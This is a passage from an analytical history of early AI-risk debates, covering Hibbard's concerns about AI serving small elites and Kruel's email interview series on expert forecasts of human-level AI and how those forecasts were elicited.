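That kind of use was close to what Hibbard feared most. In a later interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he described an imaginary system called Omniscience AI, which has a detailed model of human society and the goal of maximising profit. He also expected AI to make people less equal. Human IQs cluster around 100, he argued, and nobody is a thousand times as intelligent as the average person, but the sizes of things people make, such as ships and computers, vary enormously. If the rich can buy intelligence and use it to get richer, intelligence will vary in the same way. Average people would not be able to learn the languages of the most intelligent minds, and Hibbard thought this might effectively end democracy.

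In 2012 Hibbard complained that experts who dismissed the risks of AI had considered only the risk that it would escape all human control, which they did not take seriously. He said they overlooked the risk that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else. Muehlhauser said he was very worried about this too, but just as worried about well-meaning people who did not take unintended consequences seriously enough. Neither gave a probability for either danger, and Hibbard attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

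One reader on LessWrong thought Hibbard's fear was exaggerated. The reader argued that a project that planned to serve only an exclusive club would struggle to find money and support. Even if it succeeded, its members would care at least a little about other people. If they spent only 0.001 per cent of the AI's resources on what the rest of humanity cared about, the result would be 100,000 times worse than a Friendly AI but still far better than extinction. Another reader suggested testing the claim about money and support by replacing "AI project" with "company". The first reader's estimate of 0.001 per cent also depends on the club having no wish to harm anyone, but Hibbard had pointed out that some groups do want to harm others.

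The two dangers are more closely connected than they appear in the dialogue. An AI can serve a small group faithfully only if its makers know how to make it pursue the values they choose, so progress on Muehlhauser's problem could make Hibbard's worse. Hibbard had noted that an AI for one person avoids the problem of combining different people's values, so it may be easier to build than an AI for everyone. In his own design, the technical difference between serving everyone and serving a few could be small, because whoever draws up the list of people who count can leave most of humanity off it. In the 2015 interview he suggested that the design could give extra weight to some people, for example to reward those who develop AI.

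Hibbard proposed public education and democratic control as the remedy. When Muehlhauser doubted in 2012 that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated, Hibbard shared his frustration but pointed to the successes of the environmental and civil rights movements. By 2015 he expected some form of regulation, though he feared that companies would use lawyers and AI to make the rules impossibly complex. The United States had regulated its banks with a 37-page law in 1933, but its 2010 banking law ran to 848 pages.

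Hibbard told Muehlhauser that few people at a major conference on AI safety in January 2015 shared his political concerns. Hibbard (2017), in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an unpublished letter to the *New York Times*, warned that companies offering free AI services were "in the persuasion business" and collecting detailed information about their users. In 2019 he called for mandatory standards and, above all, for developers to be open about how their systems work and what they are for. In June 2025 he added to his list a link about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was also advocating transparency. Goertzel's doubts in 2026 about putting the right people in control of AGI were close to what Hibbard had said fourteen years earlier. But transparency only lets the public see whom an AI serves, whereas in 2012 Hibbard had wanted them to have a say in it.

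### Could anyone slow AI down?

Hibbard agreed with Muehlhauser that safety research should speed up. He was torn about slowing down capabilities research, because AI could help end poverty and disease but would be a disaster if it arrived before people had solved the technical and political problems. He argued that slowing down was impossible anyway, because businesses want to replace workers with machines and analyse their customers' data, investors want an edge in the market, armies want an edge on the battlefield, and medical researchers want cures. He concluded that any effort to slow AI down would be better spent on making it safe.

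Muehlhauser agreed that it would be very difficult but made two proposals. One was to persuade the few people doing the most promising work on AGI that progress on capabilities only left them less time to solve the safety problems. He listed scientists who had changed course for moral reasons, such as Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project, and Leo Szilard, who left physics for biology because of the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky had once wanted to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser thought that changing a few such minds might delay key insights by years or decades, just as general relativity might have come decades later without Einstein.

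His other proposal was to have machine superintelligence treated as a weapon of mass destruction. He recognized that governments that took AI so seriously might start an arms race and speed up AI development.

The examples for the first proposal show that scientists can change their minds, but not that this slows the work. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb without him. The proposal could work only if very few people could make the key discoveries, and Hibbard's list of motives suggests that companies and armies would soon pay others to try.

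Hibbard did not reply to either proposal. His argument against a slowdown would also rule out democratic control of AI, which he thought worth fighting for, because businesses and armies would resist both. His list of political movements that had succeeded against powerful interests included arms control, which has worked partly by limiting how many weapons governments build and test. If such a movement could succeed with AI, a slowdown would be hard to achieve but not impossible.

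## How Alexander Kruel ran his email interviews

Kruel emailed a short list of questions to as many people as he could and published their replies, whereas Muehlhauser argued with three people for weeks at a time. Kruel therefore collected far more opinions than Muehlhauser did, but tested each one much less.

The project grew out of a letter Kruel drafted to question Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He posted the draft on LessWrong for comment. He quoted a textbook passage about Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. He also included a paragraph about the Singularity Institute and a list of references, many of them to the institute's own material.

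Readers told him to cut most of this. One thought the references would patronise a man of Minsky's standing. Another asked why Kruel wanted to present the institute's views before asking for probabilities, since this might influence the answers. Kruel had also planned to begin by asking whether people must take AI risks "very seriously", but a reader pointed out that nobody wants a stranger to think they take risks lightly. Kruel dropped the references, the paragraph and that question, and reduced his seven questions to five.

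Minsky was the first person Kruel wrote to, and he never replied.

### Purpose, recruitment and publication

In the standard email, which the series index on LessWrong reproduces in full, Kruel addressed each recipient as "a noted expert". He said he wanted to "estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI", asked for permission to publish, and offered further reading to anyone interested. He also listed the people he had already interviewed.

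When he published the answers, he described the aim slightly differently, as both raising and estimating awareness. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic institute where one respondent, Kristinn Thórisson, worked, gives the same two aims. These aims conflict, because someone measuring an opinion should try not to change it. Kruel told LessWrong readers that nobody could know who would have the insight that led to a dangerous advance, but that if he wrote to everyone, that person would at least have heard of the risks and might think twice. This is a sensible reason to send many emails.

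Kruel said he had no "well-defined selection algorithm". He wrote to people who had many citations, a good reputation or a Wikipedia entry, or who had written relevant papers, and to anyone he found by searching for terms such as "AIXI" and "reinforcement learning". He also wrote to people suggested by LessWrong readers or linked from his other candidates' websites. A few people volunteered. He thought taking suggestions gave readers some assurance that he was not picking people to suit himself, and he said he posted every answer he had permission to post.

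That is some protection against deliberate selection, but the method had other biases. A search for "AIXI" finds people who already take general intelligence seriously, and links from one researcher's website tend to lead to like-minded colleagues. One LessWrong reader said he was not very afraid of the researchers in the first batch but was afraid of Abram Demski, who had worked on the design of a self-improving AGI. Kruel asked for the names of other people the reader feared, so that he could contact them, and Demski is on the final list.

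Kruel also left out some people because their views were already public. He saw no need to ask Goertzel, and he dropped Hibbard after finding Hibbard's old online debate with Yudkowsky. This largely explains why Wang is the only person in both Kruel's series and Muehlhauser's.

After publishing an interview, Kruel asked the respondent to check it and offered to make corrections. He said he had corrected apparent typing errors only about twice. In one of those cases, he mistakenly changed John Tromp's "Its importance grows" to "It's importance growth", which he later blamed on a "temporary lapse of sanity".

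Kruel published the interviews in batches, so later respondents could read earlier answers. The roboticist Brandon Rohrer said he had enjoyed the previous answers before giving his own, which he called "wild-ass guesses". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, an AI researcher from the first batch. The answers are therefore not fully independent, and similar dismissals of the risk may be weaker evidence than they appear.

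A sceptic who had looked at LessWrong would also have had a good reason to ignore Kruel's email, having seen how its readers treated people who disagreed with them. One reader described Hayes as "the most clueless of the bunch". Kruel passed on remarks from people he had contacted, one of whom joked that the comments might be a reason not to post anything. Another wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

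### The 36 respondents

Kruel said his subject was the academic perception of AGI, but his respondents included independent researchers and people from other fields as well as academics. The grouping below is approximate and based on each person's main work.

| Main work | Respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, or the theory of it | Wang, J. Storrs Hall, Eray Özkural, Laurent Orseau, Richard Loosemore, Monica Anderson, John Laird, Thórisson, Alexey Potapov, Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Stan Franklin, Matt Mahoney, Demski | 14 |
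| Other AI research, including robotics, machine learning and automated reasoning | Rohrer, Tim Finin, Hayes, Nils Nilsson, Bentley, David Plaisted, Hector Levesque, Paul Cohen, Alan Bundy, William Uther, Michael Dyer, Kevin Korb, Leo Pape, Donald Loveland, Michael Littman | 15 |
| Other subjects | Tromp and Peter Gacs (theoretical computer science), Timothy Gowers (mathematics), Larry Wasserman (statistics), Mark Changizi (cognitive science), Randal Koene (neuroscience and brain emulation), Richard Carrier (history and philosophy) | 7 |

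Several people could also fit in another row. Cohen held an ordinary university post in AI but wanted to raise software "babies" in game worlds, which is close to what Goertzel and Wang proposed. Tromp listed AI among his interests.

Moving a few names between rows would not change the main pattern. About two in five respondents worked on general intelligence, while most AI researchers worked on narrower tasks, so an average over all 36 would give AGI researchers far more weight than they had in the field. The last row is harder to interpret. Gowers was one of the world's leading mathematicians and could judge what it would take for a machine to do mathematics, but this did not make him an authority on how fast a machine could rewrite its own code, and Carrier was even further from the subject.

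The respondents also wrote at different times. Gyrodiot dates the series from 2011 to 2013, but only the interviews with Mahoney and Gowers clearly belong to 2013. The edit history of the LessWrong index shows that both names were added after a link to a MIRI blog post, and the Singularity Institute took the name MIRI only in 2013. The history gives no dates for the other four interviews, with six people in all, that Kruel published outside the forum.

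### How the questions changed

Kruel rewrote his questions several times, so respondents in different batches answered different things.

| Subject | First batch | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | Years by which "roughly human-level machine intelligence" is 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely | The same percentages for AI about as good as people, or better, at four kinds of work |
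| Going beyond people | No question | How much harder it will be to build an AI substantially better than people at that work |
| Academic research | No question | Whether AI will ever overwhelmingly outperform people |
| Self-improvement | Chance of going from human level to "massive superhuman intelligence" in hours, days or under five years | Chance of going from professional competence to "vastly superhuman capabilities" in the same periods |
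| Safety beforehand | Whether it is important to make AI "provably friendly" before attempting AGI | How important it is to research the risks before attempting to build an AI capable of radical self-modification |
| Extinction | Chance of extinction from "badly done AI" | Chance of extinction within 100 years from self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe |
| Other dangers, awareness of AI risk, milestones | One question on each | No questions |

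#### "Human-level" intelligence

Interviewees had the most trouble with the phrase "human-level". Hayes would not give a date because he did not think intelligence had levels. He wrote that computers were already superhuman at some things and hopeless at others, and that nobody needed an artificial person. Bentley called the phrase "largely meaningless". Uther, a machine-learning researcher, noted that computers already beat people at chess but that no robot could tidy a child's bedroom.

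Nilsson, one of the pioneers of AI, changed the question and gave dates for machines that could do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. This was clearer than what Kruel had asked, but Rohrer and Finin used no such definition, so their dates and Nilsson's are not for the same event.

A LessWrong reader suggested naming specific activities, because many people hear "human-level" and imagine the human-like robots of science fiction. Kruel settled on science, mathematics, engineering and programming, the skills a machine would need to improve itself. For a while he asked about AI that was "roughly as good as humans" at these. Another reader objected that, taken literally, this required a machine to match people at all four skills. A machine might prove theorems better than any mathematician while programming only as well as an average engineer. Kruel, writing as XiXiDu,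 then inserted "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" in *Interview Series On Risks From AI* so that such a machine would clearly count.

He also briefly tried the institute's vocabulary. In one set of questions, he asked Uther about "efficient cross-domain optimization competence", a phrase taken almost word for word from the definition of intelligence Muehlhauser had given Goertzel. The published interview contains no answer to his question about when a machine would have this competence.

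The final wording was an improvement, and a reader who saw the third batch thought the answers had become much better. But respondents still disagreed about what mattered. Dyer, a specialist in language, thought the four skills left out the most important one. He argued that technical work is the easier part for a computer and that people dominate the planet because they understand language. Cohen replied that programs had been making modest scientific discoveries since the 1970s, and that for the next few decades people would mostly want assistants rather than complete artificial scientists.

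#### Self-improvement and extinction

When Kruel first asked about the speed of self-improvement, he specified a machine that ran at human speed and had "a 100 GB Internet connection". Bentley answered that the connection was irrelevant and the question "rather silly". Uther said he'd had an internet connection for years and was not superhuman yet.

In a comment on the second batch, Paul Christiano, who later became a well-known AI safety researcher, singled out this question because he thought it was unlikely to produce useful answers and likely to make Kruel look uninformed. He also suggested merging four other questions, on extinction, friendliness, rival dangers and awareness, and making them sound less loaded. He saw some value in knowing what AI researchers thought, but feared that such questions would mainly make them "less receptive to serious arguments or discussions about AI risk".

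This was the most important criticism of the series, because it applied even if Kruel reported every answer perfectly. A professor who has dismissed an idea in public may find it harder to take seriously later. Christiano had no evidence that this happened. Kruel reported one opposite case, in which a professor told him the subject was important and promised to research it, but one case does not show how the emails affected everyone else.

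Kruel removed the internet connection from the question and later asked about a machine with roughly professional competence. He also replaced the misleading phrase "badly done AI", which he had defined as an AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". By this definition, a machine that careful engineers had tested for decades would count as badly done if nobody had proved it safe. Someone who skipped the definition would imagine a botched machine and might give a much higher probability of disaster.

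The final version drops the label but keeps the condition about proof and adds "if that is even possible". Loosemore still called it loaded, because he thought nobody could build a generally intelligent machine with unstable motives. The limit of 100 years came from Korb, who had pointed out that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1.

A busy respondent might also overlook the "if" in Kruel's question and answer how likely extinction is overall, rather than how likely it is if someone creates such a machine. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such a machine this century and a 5 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. The right answer is 5 per cent, but the chance that AI causes extinction this century is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. One reader suggested asking separately how likely the machine was and what would follow, but Kruel kept the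 single question.

#### Friendliness

Kruel took the phrase "provably friendly" from the debates around the institute. One reader who had read many posts on the subject admitted to not knowing exactly what he meant by it. Kruel replied that this did not matter much, since each expert's interpretation was "the interesting part" and introducing them to the concept was "the important part". His two aims conflicted here, because a vague question may start a useful conversation, but a "no" in reply may mean that safety is unimportant, that proof is impossible or that machines have no feelings.

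A reader proposed asking people to suppose that a dangerous AI would be possible in a hundred years and to say how important it would be to make it safe. Kruel refused because he thought this was like asking, "How important is your life to you?" The proposed wording assumed what people disagreed about, so he was right to refuse, at least if he wanted to know whether they believed in the danger. He instead asked how important it was to research the risks, which does not require anyone to believe in proofs.

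#### The dispute over Kruel's care

Some LessWrong readers thought the revisions were not enough. They complained that Kruel did not understand the institute's arguments and that his emails looked like a crank's. He admitted he had read perhaps 30 of Yudkowsky's posts. In his defence, he said he had never claimed to represent the institute, had asked it for advice on answering researchers, and had seen Muehlhauser list the interviews among useful things volunteers could do.

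The quarrel reached the series' page on the LessWrong wiki. According to the page's edit history, someone described the interviews as "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and the description was later removed. Kruel replied on the discussion page, *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, that he had twice asked the forum to help refine the questions and had changed them both times. The drafts support his account, and the charge of carelessness was unfair. He also claimed that the questions were "neutral and to the point", which is harder to accept of the early ones, since he had replaced several of them himself.

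### The question about AIXI

After the first batch, LessWrong reader Steve Rayhawk suggested asking respondents whether they knew the mathematical theories of ideal AI, such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI. He suspected that experts who didn't know these theories would assume that nobody had any idea how to build a self-improving machine. If so, their lack of concern would simply reflect that they didn't know the literature.

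Rayhawk also had a more practical reason. Most AI researchers worked with programs that could learn only within narrow limits. A program that recognises faces by adjusting a fixed set of numbers will never redesign itself, and someone who imagines future AI as a better version of such a program will find self-improvement absurd. Rayhawk hoped that mentioning other designs would act as "a conceptual speed bump" and make people think before dismissing the idea. He acknowledged that the mention might change their other answers, and that a formal study would have to control for this, for example by giving the question to only half of the respondents.

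Kruel added it as an eighth question. Some readers hoped it would also show recipients that he knew the field. Others warned that it would do the opposite, because even fairly open-minded machine-learning researchers thought AIXI was silly. One reader preferred asking how much people had read about these theories instead of a yes-or-no question, and Uther received a version with that wording.

The answers gave Rayhawk's suspicion mixed support:

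- Plaisted, who thought AI was too difficult for anyone to worry about yet, said that his research did not specifically relate to such questions.
- Loveland, who had been retired for ten years, knew something of Solomonoff's work but had not heard of Hutter. He thought it looked interesting.
- Hayes, whom Kruel asked by email after publishing his interview, knew the theory well. He regarded it as background to computer science and did not expect it to produce any great leap in AI.
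- Uther knew all the theories, and some practical approximations of AIXI "quite well". He concluded from them that AI is hard, and that the real problem is to do well enough with the resources available.

Hayes and Uther are important because they knew the theory and were still not alarmed. Ignorance may explain why some other experts were unconcerned, but not these two. Uther's conclusion was almost the same as Wang's objection to AIXI. Legg, however, had studied under Hutter and was among the most worried people in the series. Kruel would have needed many more answers from both kinds of expert to find out whether knowing the theory made people more worried on the whole, and the question is not among his final six.

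### Refusals

With the first batch, Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. Their reasons varied:

- Three said they could not answer in a meaningful way or lacked the expertise. One of them supported asking experts for probabilities, but only experts who were well informed about the subject, and might say more "in private in a bar".
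- Three objected that the questions did not allow short answers. One of these thought a "provably friendly" system was a meaningless idea.
- Two did not want to speculate. A roboticist said he was not a futurist, and another expert called speculation about AI "a waste of time" until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough.
- Two would not speak publicly, one of them because of an employer's rules.
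- One gave no reason.

Some of these refusals contain opinions as definite as those in the published interviews. One of the experts who disliked short answers did not expect human-level AI to lead straight to superhuman AI. The expert argued that many people, all with human-level intelligence, had worked on AI for a long time without producing the equivalent of even one person, so a machine of the same ability might do no better. This is a serious argument, but it does not account for the fact that people could copy such a machine thousands of times and run it faster.

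Only three people in that batch answered under their own names, and almost four times as many refused. Counting only the named answers leaves out many experts who thought a number would be misleading, and keeps those who were willing to guess or who, like Hayes, enjoyed explaining why they would not. Minsky did not reply, which tells us even less than a refusal, since he may have disagreed, been busy or never read the email.

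### The response rate and its consequences

Kruel said at one point that he was writing to every computer scientist and every AI and machine-learning researcher, "many hundreds" of them. The 36 on his list would be a response rate of 12 per cent if he emailed 300 people, 6 per cent if he emailed 600, and 4 per cent if he emailed 900. Counting the eleven printed replies as responses would raise the 6 per cent figure to about 8 per cent.

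These response rates are only guesses. Kruel was partly describing a plan, since he still had people to write to, and he gave no final count of emails. He printed refusals only with the first batch, so it is unknown how many people later wrote back to decline. The 36 also include volunteers, who should not be counted in a response rate.

With such a low response rate, the replies could mislead, because there is no reason to assume that the people who replied were typical of those who did not. Suppose Kruel wrote to 500 researchers, 50 of them worried about AI and 450 not. If 20 per cent of the worried ones replied and 6 per cent of the others did, he would have 10 worried answers and 27 unworried ones. Worried researchers would make up 27 per cent of his replies but only 10 per cent of the people he had asked. The error could also go the other way, if sceptics were keener to correct what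 they saw as a silly idea. Even a thousand replies would not remove the error if the same kinds of people kept replying.

The interviews are much better evidence of why people held their views than of how common those views were. One careful answer is enough to show that an informed person found a reason convincing. Hayes and Uther could disprove the idea that only ignorance kept experts calm, even if Kruel had interviewed nobody else. To learn how many experts agreed with them, he would have had to list researchers in advance, ask them all the same questions, and count those who never wrote back.

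## When the respondents expected human-level AI

Kruel usually began by asking respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI with roughly human ability, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Fourteen people gave all three years in the four group interviews and the individual interviews with Littman, Legg, Demski and Carrier. Their 50 per cent years ranged from 2020 to 2200, with a median of 2031.

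In the table, "human-level" stands for Kruel's early question and "four skills" for the later one about science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

| Respondent | Worked on AGI? | Question answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes | Four skills | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Anderson | Yes | Four skills | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Demski | Yes | Human-level | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
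| Legg | Yes | Human-level | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Hall | Yes | Four skills | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Özkural | Yes | Four skills | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Wang | Yes | Four skills | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Orseau | Yes | Four skills | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Carrier | No | Human-level | 2020 | 2040 | 2080 |
| Nilsson | No | 80% of human jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Rohrer | No | Human-level | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
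| Littman | No | Human-level | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Finin | No | Human-level | 2032 | 2112 | 2212 |
| Korb | No | Four skills | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |
| **Median** | | | 2020 | 2031 | 2067 |

Finin answered "20/100/200 years", which the table counts from 2012. The table leaves out Franklin and the eight people whose interviews Gyrodiot lists as never posted on LessWrong. Of the other 27 respondents, twelve gave fewer than three dates or none, and Schmidhuber received an early set of questions that did not ask for dates. Kruel published that set in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Kruel added the words "or better, perhaps unevenly" to the question only after the fourth batch, so nobody in the table answered the final version, which XiXiDu gives on the series index.

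The respondents disagreed about both the date and how sure anyone could be of it. The years by which Loosemore gave human-level AI a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance are ten years apart, while Korb's are 450 years apart. Loosemore was 90 per cent sure of it by 2025, but Nilsson, Rohrer, Littman, Finin and Korb each saw at most a 10 per cent chance by 2030. With so much disagreement, the median is a poor guide to what any one respondent thought.

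### AGI researchers and the rest

All eight AGI researchers in the table put their 50 per cent year at 2032 or earlier, and all six others put it at 2040 or later. The median is 2029 for the AGI researchers and 2057 for the others. With so few people, this could partly be chance, but the lack of overlap is striking.

The gap seems to owe more to the respondents' fields than to the change of question. The median date was 2030 for the seven who were asked the later question, about the four skills, and 2050 for the seven who were asked the earlier one, but six of those asked the later question were AGI researchers. The only one of them who wasn't, Korb, gave the latest date of all. Legg and Demski, AGI researchers who were asked the earlier question, still gave 2028 and 2027.

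All eight AGI researchers who were asked for dates gave them, compared with six of the other eighteen respondents. Four of the people who didn't give a full set of dates still made clear that they expected human-level AI after 2050. Counting these four as late answers moves the overall median from 2031 to 2045, so the 2031 median is partly a result of who was willing to name a year.

A reader of the Schmidhuber interview suggested that people who work on AGI expect it soon because they know that a technique takes some decades to develop, and they assume there will never be techniques other than the ones they know about. On this account, they conclude that AGI will arrive either within a few decades, when their own approach succeeds, or not for a very long time. The reader had noticed this pattern in answers to a survey at an earlier AGI conference and in conversations with these researchers.

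Someone replied that people expect AGI sooner the more they study the AGI literature, even if they hope it is far away, and that Legg and Schmidhuber did not seem especially prone to this bias. But people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to read that literature or make a career of it, so the field would attract people who expect AGI soon even if studying it changed nobody's mind.

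### How they arrived at a year

Most respondents gave years without explaining them. Demski was one of the few who did explain, and he reasoned from hardware. He expected computers able to simulate a human brain to become widely available between 2020 and 2030. He thought AGI would need less computing power than a brain simulation, but that the software might lag behind the hardware by five to ten years. He admitted that he had doubled and halved his estimates in the previous few minutes while thinking about them.

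Özkural and Orseau included time for the machine to learn in their estimates. Özkural supposed that researchers would certainly have the right program by 2035 and that training it might take another ten years, so he gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2045. He estimated that training an AI in basic science would cost $10 million. Orseau hoped that researchers would know by 2025 that they had built the core of an AGI, and allowed another five to twenty years for it to reach human level in most fields. Both men imagined training as something like a child's schooling. Companies now train a model in months, but they spend far more than $10 million on it.

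The most explicit calculation came from another reader of the Schmidhuber interview, whom Kruel had also invited to answer the questions. The reader guessed that a "fundamental innovation", meaning an advance as important as information theory, arrives every 25 years and that AI needs three to seven more. Counted from 2011, that puts AI between 2086 and 2186. The reader's own answers began somewhat earlier, with a 10 per cent chance by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance by 2150.

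A third reader asked why innovations should arrive at a constant rate when the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially, and guessed that research output doubles about every 15 years. If innovations speed up at the same rate, the number made after *t* years is about 0.87 × (2^(*t*/15) − 1). The third innovation would then arrive around 2043 and the seventh around 2059. Changing an assumption that neither reader could check therefore makes the later date 127 years earlier. Most of the dates in the table probably depend on similar assumptions that the respondents never wrote down.

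### Objections to "human-level"

Hayes rejected the idea of levels, writing that intelligence is too complicated to measure on a scale "like sea level". For example, he expected a self-driving car to drive better than any human because its attention would never wander and its reactions would be faster, though it would not resemble an artificial person. If "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human personality, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*, he answered that nobody would ever build one and that it was probably close to technically impossible. He pointed out that HAL failed in its mission because it was too human and had a nervous breakdown, which he called "bad engineering".

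Bentley objected on biological grounds that all life on Earth has evolved for the same length of time, and that every species is good at solving the problems that matter to it. He argued that an artificial brain would resemble a human one only if it went through a similar evolutionary history, and that otherwise it might be clever in different areas. This is a reason to expect strange machines, but it doesn't show that they will be less capable than people, since aeroplanes fly faster than birds without sharing their evolutionary history.

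One of the experts who declined to be named had a more useful objection. This person expected human-level abilities to arrive one after another, with some already here and no single identifiable event. Gacs likewise thought engineers build machines to assist people, and that machines overtake people at particular tasks only as a side effect. He predicted that people would look down on each task once a machine had mastered it, so the machines' victory "will never have to be acknowledged".

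These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but they do not make the question meaningless. Even if no one can name the day a town became a city, we can still say that it was a town in 1900 and a city in 2000. A forecaster likewise needs a reasonable test for whether AI has reached human level.

#### The employment test

In an earlier essay, Nilsson had proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" based on how many human jobs machines can do. In his answer to Kruel, he set the pass mark at around 80 per cent of jobs. He had first considered some components of intelligence separately, and thought AI was already ahead of people at chess, symbolic calculus and many kinds of planning, and probably ahead of many translators.

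LessWrong readers liked the answer but found problems with the test. One wondered whether "hold this door open" counted as a job, since a computer might do that while switched off. Another asked whether every kind of job counts equally, so that the list would include flossing horses' teeth if even one person is paid to do it. Weighting jobs by the number of people who do them avoids this, but those numbers change as machines take over jobs and people move to others.

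Both problems can make a large difference. Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 60 are drivers and the other 40 each have a different job. A machine that can only drive does 60 per cent of the work but only one of the 41 kinds of job, or about 2 per cent. If the machine replaces the drivers and they all find other work in the town, the share of current jobs it can do falls to zero, although it drives as well as before. Nilsson's test therefore needs a fixed list of jobs, such as those people had in 2012. With such a list, it is the clearest definition any respondent offered.

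### Doubters and people who would not guess

Tromp thought that in his lifetime computers would be good only at "well-defined and specialized tasks". He argued that science and engineering require too much understanding of the real world and too much contact with other people. He refused to look more than 40 years ahead. In late 2010 he had won an old $1,000 bet by beating a computer program at Go, and in January 2012 he lost a match to a stronger program. One reader took this forecasting record as modest evidence for Tromp's other predictions, but admitted that Tromp had probably been lucky to get the year right.

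Gacs gave only a rough lower limit. He noted that people had been promising great things from AI for 50 years, and thought jokes about stupid machines would not go out of date for at least another 80. Dyer referred Kruel to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he remembered as predicting human-level AI before mid-century, and said this prediction was at least 50 years too early. Dyer would not give percentages, because a breakthrough can come decades before it is cheap enough for everyone to use, as happened with mobile phones.

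Pape expected human-level AI to take at least several hundred years, because he thought that a machine with human-level intelligence would need a body and that building good bodies takes long, hard work. He advised Kruel to ask some roboticists. Kruel had asked one, Rohrer, who gave 2052.

Loveland estimated that the chance of machines being able to fully replace people would not reach 50 per cent for more than 100 years, and would reach 90 per cent in 200 years. He argued that experts are usually right about what will happen but "terrible" about when, because they do not see the obstacles. Plaisted agreed that human-level AI always takes longer than people think but gave no date, and Levesque had no idea when it would arrive.

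Two of the respondents in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* also gave no years, Uther because he considered the question badly specified, and Cohen because he thought sixty years of AI research had shown generality to be hard and specialisation easy. Since scientists specialise, he thought a narrow area of science would be easier for a machine than the common sense a home-help robot needs. He expected machines to do much of the creative work in some areas of science, as well as the drudgery.

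The field's history supports the general caution. One reader remarked that experts surveyed in 1960 would probably have predicted human-level AI for around 1980, and that taxi drivers might have done better. Another replied that forecasts should improve as researchers learn what the real difficulties are. But the respondents of 2012 had fifty more years of research to learn from, and their estimates still differed by almost two centuries.

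### Milestones

Kruel's early questions also asked for a milestone that would lead the respondent to expect human-level AI within five years. Hayes said that AI has no milestones and "no magic bullets". Demski declined because predictions about AI had mostly been wrong. The others mostly named tests of language or of learning:

- **Levesque:** reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old.
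- **Finin:** passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test.
- **Loveland:** a "pure" learning program that wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though he put three question marks after it.
- **Legg:** a machine that learns a very wide range of games from what it perceives and carries its understanding from one game to another.
- **Pape:** a team of robots that beats professional footballers. He said this would impress him, and added that the hard part would be finding humans willing to let a metal robot tackle them.
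- **Rohrer:** a robot that learns from experience in complex, unstructured surroundings. He thought this might mean that human-level AI was 20 years away, not five.

Anderson, who answered the later questions, gave dates for her own milestone, a program that truly understands a language the way a 14-year-old does. She put the chance of this at 10 per cent by 2014, 50 per cent by 2018 and 90 per cent by 2022, and thought such a program would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

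The language milestones are the easiest to check. By 2023, language models could read a long, unfamiliar passage and answer questions about it better than most ten-year-olds. They could also read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted and why, which Dyer had said IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, Watson, could not do. If Levesque's milestone was a good one, human-level AI should follow by about 2028. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before Anderson's 90 per cent date, though she might deny that it truly understands anything.

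It is less clear whether Finin's milestone has been met. By 2025, language models could pass for human in short text conversations. This is roughly what Loveland called the simplest form of the Turing test, which he expected machines to pass in about 20 years. A determined expert with several hours to ask questions would be much harder to fool. Loveland's own milestone has essentially been met, because language models learn general knowledge from text and can answer quiz questions without being built for that purpose. The physical milestones have proved harder. Robots now learn a good deal from experience, but Pape's football match is probably the furthest off.

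One reader of the Schmidhuber interview proposed a visual Turing test, in which a program that had learned from pictures of Manhattan would produce new ones realistic enough to fool people. The reader thought this "impossibly distant" in 2011, but image generators could do it little more than a decade later.

Nilsson named no single milestone, but he made perhaps the best technical prediction in the series. He wrote that Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins were on the right track with their work on deep networks that learn as the brain's cortex might. Later in 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with such a network, and most AI in the following years used the same approach.

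### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, also published his forecast on his blog. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving it unchanged. His forecast for the arrival of human-level AGI was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely year) of 2025, provided nothing "crazy" such as a nuclear war happened.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so an event is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. The distribution suits a research project, which cannot finish before today but can overrun by decades. Another LessWrong reader thought all the answers to Kruel's question should have this shape. Most have a longer gap after the 50 per cent year than before it, but Loosemore, Hall and Rohrer spaced their dates evenly.

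Legg's mean and mode are enough to work out his whole log-normal curve. Counted from the start of 2012, the mean is 16 years away and the mode 13. The natural logarithm of the ratio of mean to mode is 1.5σ², where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.37. The median is then about 14.9 years away, around the end of 2026. The 10 and 90 per cent points fall in about 2021 and 2036.

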